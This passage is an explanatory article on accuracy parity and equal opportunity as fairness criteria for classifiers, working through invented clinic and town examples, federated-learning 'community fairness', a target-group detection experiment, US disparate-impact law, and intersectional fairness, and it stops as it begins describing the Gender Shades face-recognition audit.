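# Equal accuracy across communities as a fairness criterion, and how it fits with equal opportunity

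## What does it mean to require equal accuracy across communities?

Accuracy parity is a criterion for judging whether an automated decision rule treats groups of people fairly. A rule meets it when the share of correct decisions is the same in every group specified in advance, such as every neighbourhood, hospital or race. Interest in such criteria grew quickly from about 2016, as courts, banks, employers and hospitals began using statistical predictions about individuals. The underlying question is older, and *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) points to psychometricians, who since the 1960s have studied whether educational tests are fair by looking at how well scores predict performance at school or work.

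People who want accuracy parity often want equal opportunity too. Both criteria apply to classifiers, which are rules or models that label each person or item, here as yes (positive) or no (negative). Equal opportunity requires that people who qualify for a benefit get a yes at the same rate in every protected group, meaning a group whose members share a legally or morally sensitive attribute such as race or sex.

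### One clinic's decisions

Harbour Clinic, an invented example, has 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have a certain illness. A classifier uses each patient's record to determine whether to flag them for follow-up care. There are four possible outcomes, since a patient with the illness may or may not be flagged, and so may a patient without it.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Ill (200)** | 160 true positives | 40 false negatives |
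| **Not ill (800)** | 80 false positives | 720 true negatives |

Several rates follow from the table, and nearly every fairness criterion in this field compares one or more of them across groups.

- The base rate is the share of patients whose true label is positive: 200 of 1,000, or 20%.
- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct: 160 plus 720 out of 1,000, or 88%.
- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of ill patients whom the classifier flags: 160 of 200, or 80%. The other 20% make up the false negative rate (FNR).
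- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of healthy patients whom the classifier flags: 80 of 800, or 10%. The other 90% make up the true negative rate (TNR).

Here, "positive" refers to whatever the classifier is meant to detect, good or bad, such as an illness, a creditworthy borrower or, in criminal justice, a future arrest.

All of these rates need a true label to compare the decision with. At a clinic, a later diagnosis might provide that label. Elsewhere the record can be incomplete or skewed, and accuracy then means agreement with that record. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of lending, where a bank learns whether people repay only if it has lent them money. Their other example is pretrial risk assessment, where re-arrest stands in for crime although the police may arrest members of some groups more readily for the same conduct.

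### The criteria as formulas

Write Y for the true label and Ŷ for the classifier's decision, each 1 for yes and 0 for no, and read P( … | … ) as the probability of what stands before the bar among the people described after it. Accuracy parity then says that for any two named groups g and h

P(Ŷ = Y | group g) = P(Ŷ = Y | group h).

Requiring equal accuracy across communities means that a randomly chosen member of one group must be as likely to receive a correct decision as a randomly chosen member of any other. Mitchell and colleagues call this "equal accuracy" and say one might want it, for example, in a diagnostic tool, so that the tool works equally well for patients of all races or genders.

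Equal opportunity comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. With A for a protected attribute that takes the values 0 and 1, it says

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1).

This is equality of the true positive rate (TPR). In their loan example, people who would pay the money back should have the same chance of getting the loan regardless of the protected attribute. The formula does not constrain how people who would default are treated. At the clinic, it would compare ill patients' chances of being flagged across races and leave out healthy patients.

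Hardt and colleagues derived equal opportunity by relaxing a stricter criterion of their own, equalized odds:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 1 and for y = 0.

Equalized odds requires the same TPR and the same FPR in every protected group. It is also called separation or error rate balance. Hardt and colleagues write that it enforces "equal accuracy in all demographics". They mean that the classifier is as accurate on qualified people in one group as in any other, and likewise for unqualified people. The phrase is easy to misunderstand because overall accuracy, such as the 88% in the clinic example, can still differ between groups.

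Equal opportunity also assumes that the positive label is the good one to have, as it is in Hardt and colleagues' setting, where it means repaying a loan or earning a promotion. When a court tool treats re-arrest as the positive label, the people with a claim to be recognised are those who are not re-arrested, so equal opportunity concerns the true negative rate. At the clinic, illness is the positive label, and the patients who are ill are also the ones with a claim to care.

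### Two kinds of success in one number

A classifier can be right about a person in two ways. It can say yes to someone whose true label is yes, or no to someone whose true label is no. A group's accuracy adds the two together, each weighted by how common that sort of person is in the group:

accuracy = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × TNR.

At Harbour Clinic this gives 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.16 + 0.72 = 0.88. Four fifths of the patients are healthy, so accuracy there mostly measures how well the classifier handles healthy patients.

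Another invented clinic, Hill Clinic, also has 1,000 patients, of whom 500 are ill. The classifier again flags 80% of the ill patients and 10% of the healthy ones, so it is right about 400 ill and 450 healthy patients, and its accuracy is 85%. Nobody at Hill Clinic is treated worse than a patient in the same condition at Harbour Clinic. Accuracy is lower at Hill Clinic because more of its patients are ill, and the classifier makes mistakes more often on ill patients than on healthy ones.

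The table compares these figures with those for a useless classifier that flags nobody and for a hiring example in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020), where eight women and eight men apply for a job.

| | Base rate | TPR | TNR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour Clinic | 20% | 80% | 90% | 88% |
| Hill Clinic | 50% | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Harbour Clinic, nobody flagged | 20% | 0% | 100% | 80% |
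| Hill Clinic, nobody flagged | 50% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Hiring example, women | 87.5% | 57% | 100% | 62.5% |
| Hiring example, men | 25% | 100% | 50% | 62.5% |

A classifier that flags nobody meets equalized odds because its true and false positive rates are zero at both clinics. Hardt and colleagues note that constant classifiers always meet this criterion. But this classifier's accuracy is 80% at one clinic and 50% at the other, only because the clinics have different shares of ill patients.

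In the hiring example, the classifier decides five of eight cases correctly in each group, but it makes different kinds of errors. Seven of the eight women are qualified, and the classifier wrongly rejects three of them. Only two of the eight men are qualified, and the classifier accepts both but also wrongly accepts three unqualified men. It makes no other errors in either group.

A classifier that satisfies equalized odds has equal overall accuracy across groups only if the groups have the same base rate or the TPR equals the TNR. Makhlouf and colleagues state as a proposition that such a classifier always has equal overall accuracy, but the two clinics are a counterexample.

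*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017), a survey by University of Pennsylvania researchers, illustrates the second condition with an invented parole example. Of 1,000 women, half fail on parole, and of 1,500 men, two thirds fail. An algorithm correctly identifies 60% of the failures and 60% of the successes in each group, so its accuracy is 60% for both despite their different base rates. Berk and colleagues then retune the algorithm for the men so that it makes as many false positives as false negatives, as it already does for the women. It now catches 80% of the men who fail, and its accuracy for men rises to 73% while for women it stays at 60%. This adjustment breaks both accuracy parity and equalized odds. Whether a classifier can meet accuracy parity and equal opportunity together therefore depends on base rates as well as on the classifier.

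### Which groups?

None of the formulas fixes the groups. Somebody has to choose them, and the literature draws on three sorts.

Protected groups have the closest tie to law, because discrimination statutes in employment, credit and housing list the protected characteristics. Mitchell and colleagues add that other attributes may be sensitive because of a history of oppression, and that the relevant racial categories vary between cultural settings.

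A community is a group of people who share a place, an institution or some other feature. *Post-Fair Federated Learning* (Duan, Tian and colleagues, 2024) defines communities as geographically distinct populations, such as neighbourhoods that each rely on a single health clinic, but its experiments use the word more loosely. The communities are people with and without a PhD in income data, seven sources of admission in hospital records, including the emergency room and clinic referral, and age bands in a collection of skin images. The mathematics works for any feature that sorts people into groups without overlap. Whether people would object to lower accuracy for a group such as patients transferred from another hospital is a separate question.

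An intersectional subgroup consists of people who share a combination of attributes. In the hospital records, Duan and colleagues chose African-American women over 60 as the protected group. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw brought the idea to prominence by analysing lawsuits in which Black women failed to win redress for discrimination that affected neither white women nor Black men.

Every patient belongs to both a community and a protected group, and the two criteria often apply to different groupings of the same people. A city might want its classifier to be equally accurate in every neighbourhood and also to find ill patients at the same rate in every race. Duan and colleagues apply equal opportunity to race and sex because, in their reading, most legal standards on discrimination concern the true positive rate. For neighbourhoods they prefer accuracy, which also reflects services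 given to people who do not need them.

Suppose the 700 ill patients at the two invented clinics divide by race as follows. Each cell gives how many ill patients the classifier flags and how many there are in total.

| | Harbour Clinic | Hill Clinic | Both clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patients | 125 of 150 | 85 of 100 | 210 of 250 (84%) |
| Black patients | 35 of 50 | 315 of 400 | 350 of 450 (78%) |
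| All ill patients | 160 of 200 | 400 of 500 | 560 of 700 (80%) |

Accuracy parity over communities compares the accuracy of 88% at Harbour Clinic with 85% at Hill Clinic, regardless of race. Equal opportunity over race compares true positive rates (TPRs) of 84% and 78%, regardless of clinic. Checking accuracy parity also requires the classifier's results for the 1,300 healthy patients, who are not in this table. Duan and colleagues calculate the TPR over everyone in the network, as in the last column. Requiring equal TPRs across races within each clinic would be a different criterion, and it would not guarantee equal TPRs overall where race and neighbourhood are correlated.

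### Where the criterion comes from

The modern argument over error rates began with COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to have received a high-risk label. The tool's developer replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both races. Academics then began to catalogue different definitions of fairness.

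Berk and colleagues listed six kinds of fairness, starting with overall accuracy equality. It requires the share of correct results in a table like the clinic's to be the same for each protected group. They were lukewarm about this definition. It treats true negatives and true positives as equally desirable, and they wrote that people do not commonly use it because it does not distinguish accuracy for successes from accuracy for failures.

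Berk and colleagues distinguish equal accuracy from "accuracy equity", a phrase from the developer's side of the COMPAS dispute, and call the two ideas related in spirit but formally different. Accuracy equity concerns the area under the ROC curve, which plots the best TPR a scoring model can reach at each FPR as its cut-off moves. The area measures how well the scores separate people who reoffend from people who don't. A tool can have equal areas for two races and still have unequal accuracy once a court fixes a cut-off.

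Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016) at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems had also reached this criterion, by a different route. Their paper, *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, starts from two terms in discrimination law. Disparate treatment means that a decision changes with a person's sensitive attribute, and disparate impact means that outcomes fall more heavily on one group than on another. Neither considers whether the decisions are correct, so the paper adds disparate mistreatment, which occurs when the rate of wrong decisions differs between groups. That rate can be the overall misclassification rate, the FPR, the FNR, the share of positive decisions that are wrong, or the share of negative decisions that are wrong. Accuracy is one minus the overall misclassification rate, so requiring groups to have equal misclassification rates is the same as requiring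 accuracy parity.

Zafar and colleagues thought their criterion, disparate mistreatment, suited cases where reliable true labels exist. They thought disparate impact was a more useful criterion where past decisions are doubtful, as in hiring.

Their illustration has six pedestrians, three men and three women, and three fictitious classifiers that decide whom the police should stop on suspicion of carrying a weapon. One classifier is right about all three men but only one woman, and another is right about two men and one woman, so both show disparate mistreatment. The third passes because it is right about one man and one woman, and its FPR and FNR also match across the sexes. The definition requires equal accuracy but sets no minimum, and the women are classified no more accurately by the classifier that passes than by the two that fail.

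It is hard to tell how established the criterion is, and researchers may have defined it more often than they used it. Berk and colleagues described it as little used, but two years later, in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019) called accuracy parity a common definition in the fairness literature and credited it to Zafar and colleagues. In *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Group Fairness*, Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022) called overall accuracy equality well studied, but noted that nobody had yet worked out the form of the most accurate classifier that satisfies it.

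### Federated learning and "community fairness"

Work on federated learning extended the criterion from protected groups to communities. In federated learning, many devices or institutions train one shared model while each keeps its own data. A central server sends the current model to the participants, and each trains it a little further on its own records and sends back the updated parameters, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. The server averages these and sends out the result, repeating the cycle until the model stabilizes. Hospitals are interested in this method because patient records never leave the building. In FedAvg, one of the leading procedures, a participant's weight in the average is usually its share of all the records. A hospital with 9,000 patients then counts nine times as much as one with 1,000, so the finished model may work well for the large hospital and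 poorly for the small one.

Li and colleagues compared this problem to sharing a wireless network, where an operator who allocates transmission time to maximise total traffic may leave some users with a very poor connection. They suggested that the shared model is also a resource, and that one can ask how evenly it serves its users. They changed the training objective to give more weight to devices on which the model does badly, with a parameter q that sets how much more. Their informal definition calls one model fairer than another when its accuracy is more uniform across devices, and they measured uniformity mainly by the variance of that accuracy.

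Li and colleagues described their aim as a relaxed version of accuracy parity. A federated network may contain millions of phones whose data differ greatly, so they thought it made no sense to demand identical accuracy on each.

Duan and colleagues, at the University of Notre Dame, removed the relaxation. Their networks consist of a handful of clinics rather than millions of phones, and their definition of community fairness requires P(Ŷ = Y) to be the same in every community. They credit the idea to Li and colleagues, and for the phrase they also cite Australian fieldwork on how residents judged a planned wind farm and a cut in irrigation water. In that research, community fairness meant whether people accepted a decision as fair, which depended on who gained and on how the authorities had reached the decision. Different groups within a community cared about different parts of this. The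 formula keeps only the community as the unit of concern, so a network can satisfy it without consulting anyone.

Some work on fairness in federated learning uses a criterion other than equal accuracy. *AFed* (2025), for instance, adopts demographic parity, which requires the same share of positive decisions for each sensitive group, whether or not those decisions are correct.

Exact equality is a demanding target, and Duan and colleagues also define a version with tolerances. The TPRs of two protected groups may differ by at most ε, and each community's error rate may differ from the average over communities by at most δ. With δ = 0.02, two communities can be as much as four percentage points apart. Duan and colleagues report two figures. The accuracy gap is the highest community accuracy minus the lowest, and the equal opportunity gap is the difference in TPR between protected groups. For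 the two invented clinics, the accuracy gap is three points and the equal opportunity gap is about six. Each clinic's error rate is 1.5 points from their average, so the classifier meets the accuracy criterion with δ = 0.02, but it fails equal opportunity even with ε = 0.04.

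## Why ask for equal accuracy rather than an equal true positive rate?

Duan and colleagues required an equal true positive rate across races but not across neighbourhoods. They gave two reasons, one about what neighbourhoods receive from a city and one about American employment law. A separate argument for equal accuracy comes from research on online speech, where false positives and false negatives may do equal harm.

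### Services that reach people who do not need them

A classifier can satisfy equal opportunity and still give a benefit to any number of people who do not qualify for it. Duan and colleagues object that, when the groups are communities and the benefit is a public service, some communities could end up with a surplus.

Suppose two towns, Ashby and Milton, each have 1,000 residents, 500 of whom are ill. A classifier flags 450 of the ill residents in each town, so the true positive rate is 90% in both and equal opportunity holds. It flags no healthy residents in Ashby, but it flags 200 of the 500 healthy residents in Milton. Milton therefore gets 650 follow-up appointments and Ashby gets 450, although both have the same number of ill residents. The difference shows up in accuracy, which is 95% in Ashby and 75% in Milton.

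The argument is strongest when the service is scarce. If both towns share a budget, some of Milton's 200 unneeded appointments might have gone to Ashby's 50 missed patients. If the service costs almost nothing to extend, as with reminder letters, a surplus in one town hardly harms the other.

Duan and colleagues give the example of a hospital network that provides as many clinics per head in the countryside as in the city, yet whose rural residents may still feel worse served because they have to travel farther. The example supports their broader point that city leaders want every neighbourhood to feel it has the same access to health care, but it gives no particular reason to choose accuracy over the TPR, since neither measures travel.

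Equalized odds would address the surplus more directly, because it would require Ashby and Milton to have the same FPR as well as the same TPR. But it imposes two conditions on each additional community, while accuracy parity imposes one. Accuracy parity therefore makes it easier to find a good classifier when a network has many communities, but it also allows different kinds of errors in different towns.

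### Where a miss and a false alarm are equally bad

Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2025), in *Fairly Accurate*, base their argument for equal accuracy on the consequences of errors. They study target-group detection, which means identifying the group or groups a social media post is directed at or about. A post can be about a group without being hostile to it. One of their examples is a remark that women and non-white people are disadvantaged in hiring, which annotators marked as being about six racial groups. Platforms could use such a detector as a first step towards finding abuse, since words that are harmless in general can be harmful when aimed at a particular group.

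Researchers developed most fairness criteria for decisions that hand out goods or burdens, where the two kinds of error do different amounts of harm. Gupta and colleagues give the example of loans, where refusing someone who would have repaid may harm society more than lending to someone who defaults. They argue that in target-group detection, mistaking a post about Latinx people for one about Black people is as bad as the reverse. They compare this to marketing medicines to two groups of patients who need different drugs for different diseases, where a mix-up in either direction means that someone misses the right drug.

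Accuracy suits tasks such as choosing between two diseases, where neither answer is naturally the "positive" one. Calculating a true positive rate would mean arbitrarily picking one disease as positive, whereas accuracy is the same whichever is picked. When a clinic decides whom to follow up, or a bank decides whom to lend to, one of the two answers is the benefit, so that answer is the natural positive.

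Groups also mean something different in this task. The detector gives seven yes-or-no answers for every post, one for each racial or ethnic group. Its accuracy for Native Americans is the share of posts it correctly identifies as being about Native Americans or not, which is not the accuracy that Native American users experience. At the clinics, by contrast, each patient belongs to one community, and a community's accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on that community's patients.

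Gupta and colleagues assume, without measuring this, that misses and false alarms do equal harm. They accept that in judging whether a post is toxic, a gap in misses can be unjust, since moderation protects the people under attack. But they treat finding the target as a separate task. This separation is open to doubt, because a detector that fails to identify whom a post is about may let abuse through. Gupta and colleagues reply that false alarms do harm too. If researchers train a toxicity model on posts that a detector has wrongly attributed to a small group, the model will probably not learn to recognise abuse of that group.

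They illustrate the point with 200 invented posts about each group, of which a detector should flag 100 for group A and 20 for group B. A detector with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 30% for both groups satisfies equalized odds. It raises 30 false alarms for group A and 54 for group B, and its accuracy is 75% for A and 71% for B. Another detector is 77% accurate for both groups and raises 41 false alarms for B.

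The comparison is less favourable to accuracy parity than it looks, because the detector with equal accuracy also satisfies equalized odds to within rounding. Its FPR is 23% for both groups and its TPRs are 77% and 75%, a difference of less than one post in group B. Group B does better because this detector raises fewer false alarms for both groups. Gupta and colleagues also prove that equalized odds and accuracy parity usually conflict when base rates differ, but their example is an exception because the TPR equals the TNR.

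### Training a detector for equal error

Gupta and colleagues then built the criterion into training. A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters to reduce a number called the loss, and theirs was

loss = overall error + λ × the sum, over every pair of groups i and j, of (error for i − error for j)².

Here each group's error is its cross-entropy, a smooth substitute for the error rate that grows as the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. The overall error is the sum of the groups' errors, and λ sets how much equality counts relative to it. The penalty compares all 21 pairs of the seven groups and is zero only when all seven errors are equal.

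Gupta and colleagues prefer comparing pairs of groups to measuring each group's distance from the mean, partly because a computer can work on the pairs in parallel. They also say that distances from the mean can mask differences between individual groups. But for seven groups, the sum of squared differences over all pairs is exactly seven times the sum of squared distances from the mean, so switching from one method to the other only rescales λ.

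The posts came from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, a collection of YouTube, Twitter and Reddit posts in which annotators had marked the groups each post was about. Gupta and colleagues kept the 44,816 posts about at least one of seven racial or ethnic groups, and used 36,412 for training and 8,404 for testing. Their model was a small trainable network on top of DistilBERT, an existing language model whose parameters they left unchanged.

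They trained this model five times with each of three losses. The first contained only the overall error. The second, called CLA, added a term meant to equalise the false negative rate, which would give equal opportunity, although its formula also penalises unequal errors on posts that are not about a group. The third was the pairwise loss. The table gives each group's balanced accuracy, the mean of its TPR and TNR.

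| Balanced accuracy (%) | No fairness term | Equalising misses (CLA) | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 86.9 | 85.3 | 83.9 |
| Middle Eastern | 84.9 | 84.6 | 83.4 |
| Latinx | 81.1 | 81.7 | 83.5 |
| Asian | 80.3 | 82.5 | 83.2 |
| White | 75.0 | 80.4 | 82.6 |
| Pacific Islander | 67.9 | 74.9 | 78.3 |
| Native American | 65.0 | 73.9 | 79.0 |
| Average of the seven | 77.3 | 80.5 | 82.0 |
| Largest gap | 21.9 | 11.4 | 5.5 |

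The pairwise loss cut the largest gap between groups from 21.9 points to 5.5, about half the gap that remained under CLA, while the average rose from 77.3 to 82.0. About two thirds of the gains came from the Native American and Pacific Islander groups, which had the fewest posts about them and the worst results under the model without a fairness term. The two groups with the best results under that model fell, the Black group by 3.1 points and the Middle Eastern group by 1.5.

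Gupta and colleagues suggest that the extra constraint raised the average because information about groups helped training reach a better solution. The average also counts every group equally, however few posts are about it, so large improvements for two small groups raise it a lot.

They also trained detectors for two groups at a time and found a similar pattern. For Latinx and Middle Eastern targets, the gap shrank from 7.3 points to 0.6, and both groups improved. The gap shrank from 5.7 to 1.2 for Asian and Black targets, and from 6.7 to 2.1 for white and Latinx targets. In both of these pairs, though, the better-served group lost up to 1.5 points.

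CLA found the largest share of the posts about each group, 68% on average against 58% with no fairness term. But on average only 54% of its alarms were correct, against 71% with no fairness term. Overall, 12.1% of the yes-or-no answers were wrong under CLA, 7.7% with no fairness term and 6.9% under the pairwise loss. Someone who thinks misses are far worse than false alarms could reasonably prefer CLA.

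Gupta and colleagues argued for plain accuracy, but their results for groups use balanced accuracy. Most posts are not about any given group, so a detector that never answered "Pacific Islander" would have a high plain accuracy for that group. Gupta and colleagues therefore weighted the yes and no answers within each group so that both kinds had the same total influence.

This weighting changes what the criterion means. Harbour Clinic and Hill Clinic, with plain accuracies of 88% and 85%, both have a balanced accuracy of 85%, because balanced accuracy does not depend on the share of patients who are ill. Any classifier that meets equalized odds has equal balanced accuracy across groups, so the conflict Gupta and colleagues prove does not arise for balanced accuracy, the measure in their main results.

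Balanced accuracy also treats the two errors differently, although the case for accuracy rested on their being equally bad. In the invented example, 20 posts are about group B and 180 are not. A miss lowers group B's balanced accuracy by 2.5 points and a false alarm lowers it by less than 0.3, so a miss counts nine times as much.

Their experiment is good evidence that a pairwise penalty can even out balanced accuracy across groups without raising the overall error rate. It is much weaker evidence about gaps in plain accuracy, because they report plain accuracy only for all seven groups pooled.

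### What a single accuracy figure can hide

Ashby and Milton had equal TPRs, but Milton had a large surplus. Suppose the towns adopt a classifier that is 90% accurate in both. In Ashby it misses 100 of the 500 ill residents and raises no false alarms. In Milton it finds all 500 ill residents and also flags 100 healthy people.

| | Ill and flagged | Ill and missed | Healthy and flagged | TPR | Accuracy | Appointments |
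|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal TPRs: Ashby | 450 | 50 | 0 | 90% | 95% | 450 |
| Equal TPRs: Milton | 450 | 50 | 200 | 90% | 75% | 650 |
| Equal accuracy: Ashby | 400 | 100 | 0 | 80% | 90% | 400 |
| Equal accuracy: Milton | 500 | 0 | 100 | 100% | 90% | 600 |

The accuracy gap is zero, so the classifier satisfies community fairness exactly. But an ill person in Ashby has a one in five chance of going without follow-up care, while an ill person in Milton has no such risk. Different base rates cannot explain this, because half the residents are ill in both towns. Balanced accuracy would not reveal it either, since it is 90% in each.

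The example also weakens the argument about surplus services. Milton receives 200 more appointments than Ashby under both the equal-accuracy and the equal-TPR classifiers. Accuracy parity counts false positives, but fewer misses in the same community can offset them, so it does not prevent the surplus that worried Duan and colleagues. In this example, it also makes the shortage in Ashby worse.

Accuracy can also mislead when a condition is rare. If 10 of a town's 1,000 residents have an illness, a classifier that always answers no is correct for 990 people, so its accuracy is 99%. A classifier that finds nine of the ten patients but raises 30 false alarms is correct for 969 people, so its accuracy is 96.9%. The first classifier scores higher even though it finds no patients, which statisticians call the accuracy paradox.

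When a condition is rare, accuracy can also hide differences between communities. With a base rate of 1%, a fall in the TPR from 100% to zero lowers accuracy by only one percentage point. A classifier could find every patient in one town and none in another, make no other errors, and still meet Duan and colleagues' relaxed definition with δ = 0.02. Equal TPRs are not a complete safeguard, since a classifier that always answers no has a TPR of zero everywhere. But that failure is obvious from a TPR of zero and not from an accuracy of 99%.

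Both problems support Berk and colleagues' criticism that accuracy treats the two kinds of correct prediction as equally important. Gupta and colleagues accept this criticism for decisions that distribute benefits and burdens, and say researchers do not usually consider accuracy parity a desirable measure for them. Makhlouf and colleagues list the cost of misclassification among the characteristics that should guide the choice of a criterion, along with whether true labels exist, whether base rates differ and whether any regulation applies.

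Defenders of accuracy can answer that nothing obliges anyone to count the errors equally. Let w be the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. A community's weighted error is then

(w × misses + false alarms) ÷ number of people.

With w = 1, the weighted error is the ordinary error rate, and requiring it to be equal across communities is accuracy parity. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the 90%-accurate classifier has a weighted error of 0.5 in Ashby and 0.1 in Milton, so it no longer meets the equal-error requirement. Gupta and colleagues' loss can include such weights.

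Counting each miss as w false alarms answers the complaint that accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad, but somebody has to choose w, and a patient, a clinic manager and a taxpayer may each choose differently. Misses can also still offset false alarms. With w = 5, 20 misses in one town offset 100 false alarms in another. As w grows, the criterion approaches an equal number of misses per resident. That is the same as an equal TPR only where the towns have the same base rate, since a town with a larger share of ill residents has more misses per resident at any given TPR below 100%.

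### What American employment law requires

Duan and colleagues' legal reason concerns protected groups. They say that most standards mandate consistent TPRs, and they cite a 1975 work for their example, the standards of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The EEOC is the federal agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work.

The EEOC's best-known numerical standard, the four-fifths rule, compares selection rates rather than true positive rates. The rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom an employer hires or promotes. If the rate for one race, sex or ethnic group is below four fifths of the rate for the most successful group, federal agencies generally regard that as evidence of adverse impact. The rule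 does not consider which applicants were qualified, and nobody can calculate a true positive rate without that information.

In Makhlouf and colleagues' hiring example, a classifier meets the four-fifths threshold for selection rates but has very different true positive rates for women and men. It accepts four of eight women (50%) and five of eight men (62.5%), so the women's selection rate is exactly four fifths of the men's. But it accepts only 57% of the qualified women and all of the qualified men.

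The reverse can also happen. If half the male applicants and a fifth of the female applicants are qualified, an employer who hires every qualified applicant and no one else has a TPR of 100% for both sexes, but the women's selection rate is two fifths of the men's, well below the threshold.

Falling below the threshold does not in itself make a practice unlawful. The governing statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which the Supreme Court read in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) as prohibiting some practices that are neutral on their face but exclude one group more than another. Congress wrote this disparate-impact doctrine into the statute in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps of a disparate-impact claim. The person suing must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate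 impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Qualifications matter at the second step, where the employer has to defend the test or screening tool. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes that the legal standard for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. She worries that AI screening tools reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain. A similar concern motivates equal opportunity, but the three-step test does not require equal TPRs.

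The federal government has turned against much of this framework. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a lower priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. It objects that they allow for liability based on unequal effects alone and so push employers to make decisions based on race.

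In the Office's reading, unequal results matter only as evidence of likely intentional discrimination. Aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are presumed to be related to the job, and an employer needs to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose.

The opinion leaves the statute in place. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, warns that employers can still face disparate-impact liability under Title VII because the opinion does not have the force of law. Private claims and state-law claims also survive, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026).

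The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson have published a reply defending the validity of disparate impact doctrine. In the abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), they accuse the Office of mischaracterising the standard of proof. The guidelines were still in effect when the June opinion came out, but the EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

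The dispute is about selection rates, business necessity and intent, and neither side argues for a rule requiring equal TPRs. So the reason for applying equal opportunity to race and sex has to be moral. People who qualify for something have a claim to it that does not depend on their race or sex. An ill person in Ashby could make much the same claim against a classifier that is better at finding ill people in Milton.

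Federal policy in 2026 may also hinder the use of one method of equalising TPRs. Duan and colleagues' procedure randomly changes some of a classifier's decisions, with probabilities that depend on the person's protected attribute. The Office of Legal Counsel regards even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if an employer makes it to alter the racial balance. An employer who used the procedure to equalise TPRs by race would be taking race into account openly.

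## What changes when the groups are intersections of several attributes?

Anti-discrimination statutes list race and sex as separate characteristics, and people who test classifiers often check one characteristic at a time. A classifier can pass each of these checks and still serve one combination, such as Black women, much worse than another. Equality over each attribute separately is called marginal fairness, because the figures for single attributes appear in the margins of a table. Equality over combinations of attributes is called intersectional fairness.

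### Equal by sex and equal by area

An invented health service uses a classifier on 1,000 patients, with 250 in each combination of area and sex. The table gives its accuracy.

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Urban** | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| **Rural** | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| **Both areas** | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Accuracy is 80% for each area and each sex, so the classifier satisfies accuracy parity on both attributes. But an urban woman is three times as likely as an urban man to receive a wrong decision. Accuracy by area and by sex would still be 80% if the four figures inside the table were 100%, 60%, 60% and 100%.

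Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named the problem after the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party. In their example, half the population is Black and half is white, and half of each race is male. The classifier says yes to every Black man and every white woman, and no to everyone else, so half of each race and half of each sex get a yes. If qualifications are spread at random, equal opportunity also holds for race and for sex separately, with a TPR of 50% for each group. But the TPR is 100% for Black men and white women, and zero for Black women and white men.

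Comparing accuracy across all four combinations would not reveal the problem with this classifier. Half the people in each combination are qualified, so the classifier is 50% accurate in each one, whether it accepts everyone there or rejects everyone. It satisfies accuracy parity over the combinations but violates equal opportunity as badly as a classifier can.

*One-vs.-One Mitigation of Intersectional Bias* (Kobayashi and Nakao, 2020) gives a loan example based on the four-fifths rule. A lender accepts 80% of white men, 87% of white women, all non-white men and no non-white women. The acceptance rate for women is 87% of the rate for men, and the rate for non-white applicants is 81% of the white rate, so both comparisons satisfy the rule. The percentages are consistent with a pool of 54 applicants that includes only three non-white women, too few to change the overall rate for women much.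 The same arithmetic applies to accuracy. If a subgroup makes up a tenth of all women and the classifier is 30 points less accurate for it than for other women, it lowers the accuracy for all women by only three points.

According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), Kearns and colleagues found in later experiments that common methods for equalising results often met the constraint for each attribute but still left substantial violations for combinations of attributes.

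### Two audits of face recognition

The best-known measurements of an intersectional gap come from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested software that classifies a person's sex from a photograph. The products tested were those offered by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ in April and May 2017. Existing collections of test photographs contained few darker-skinned women, who made up 4.4% of the people in one US government benchmark, so Buolamwini and Gebru gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because they have many women in parliament and populations at opposite ends of the range of skin colour.

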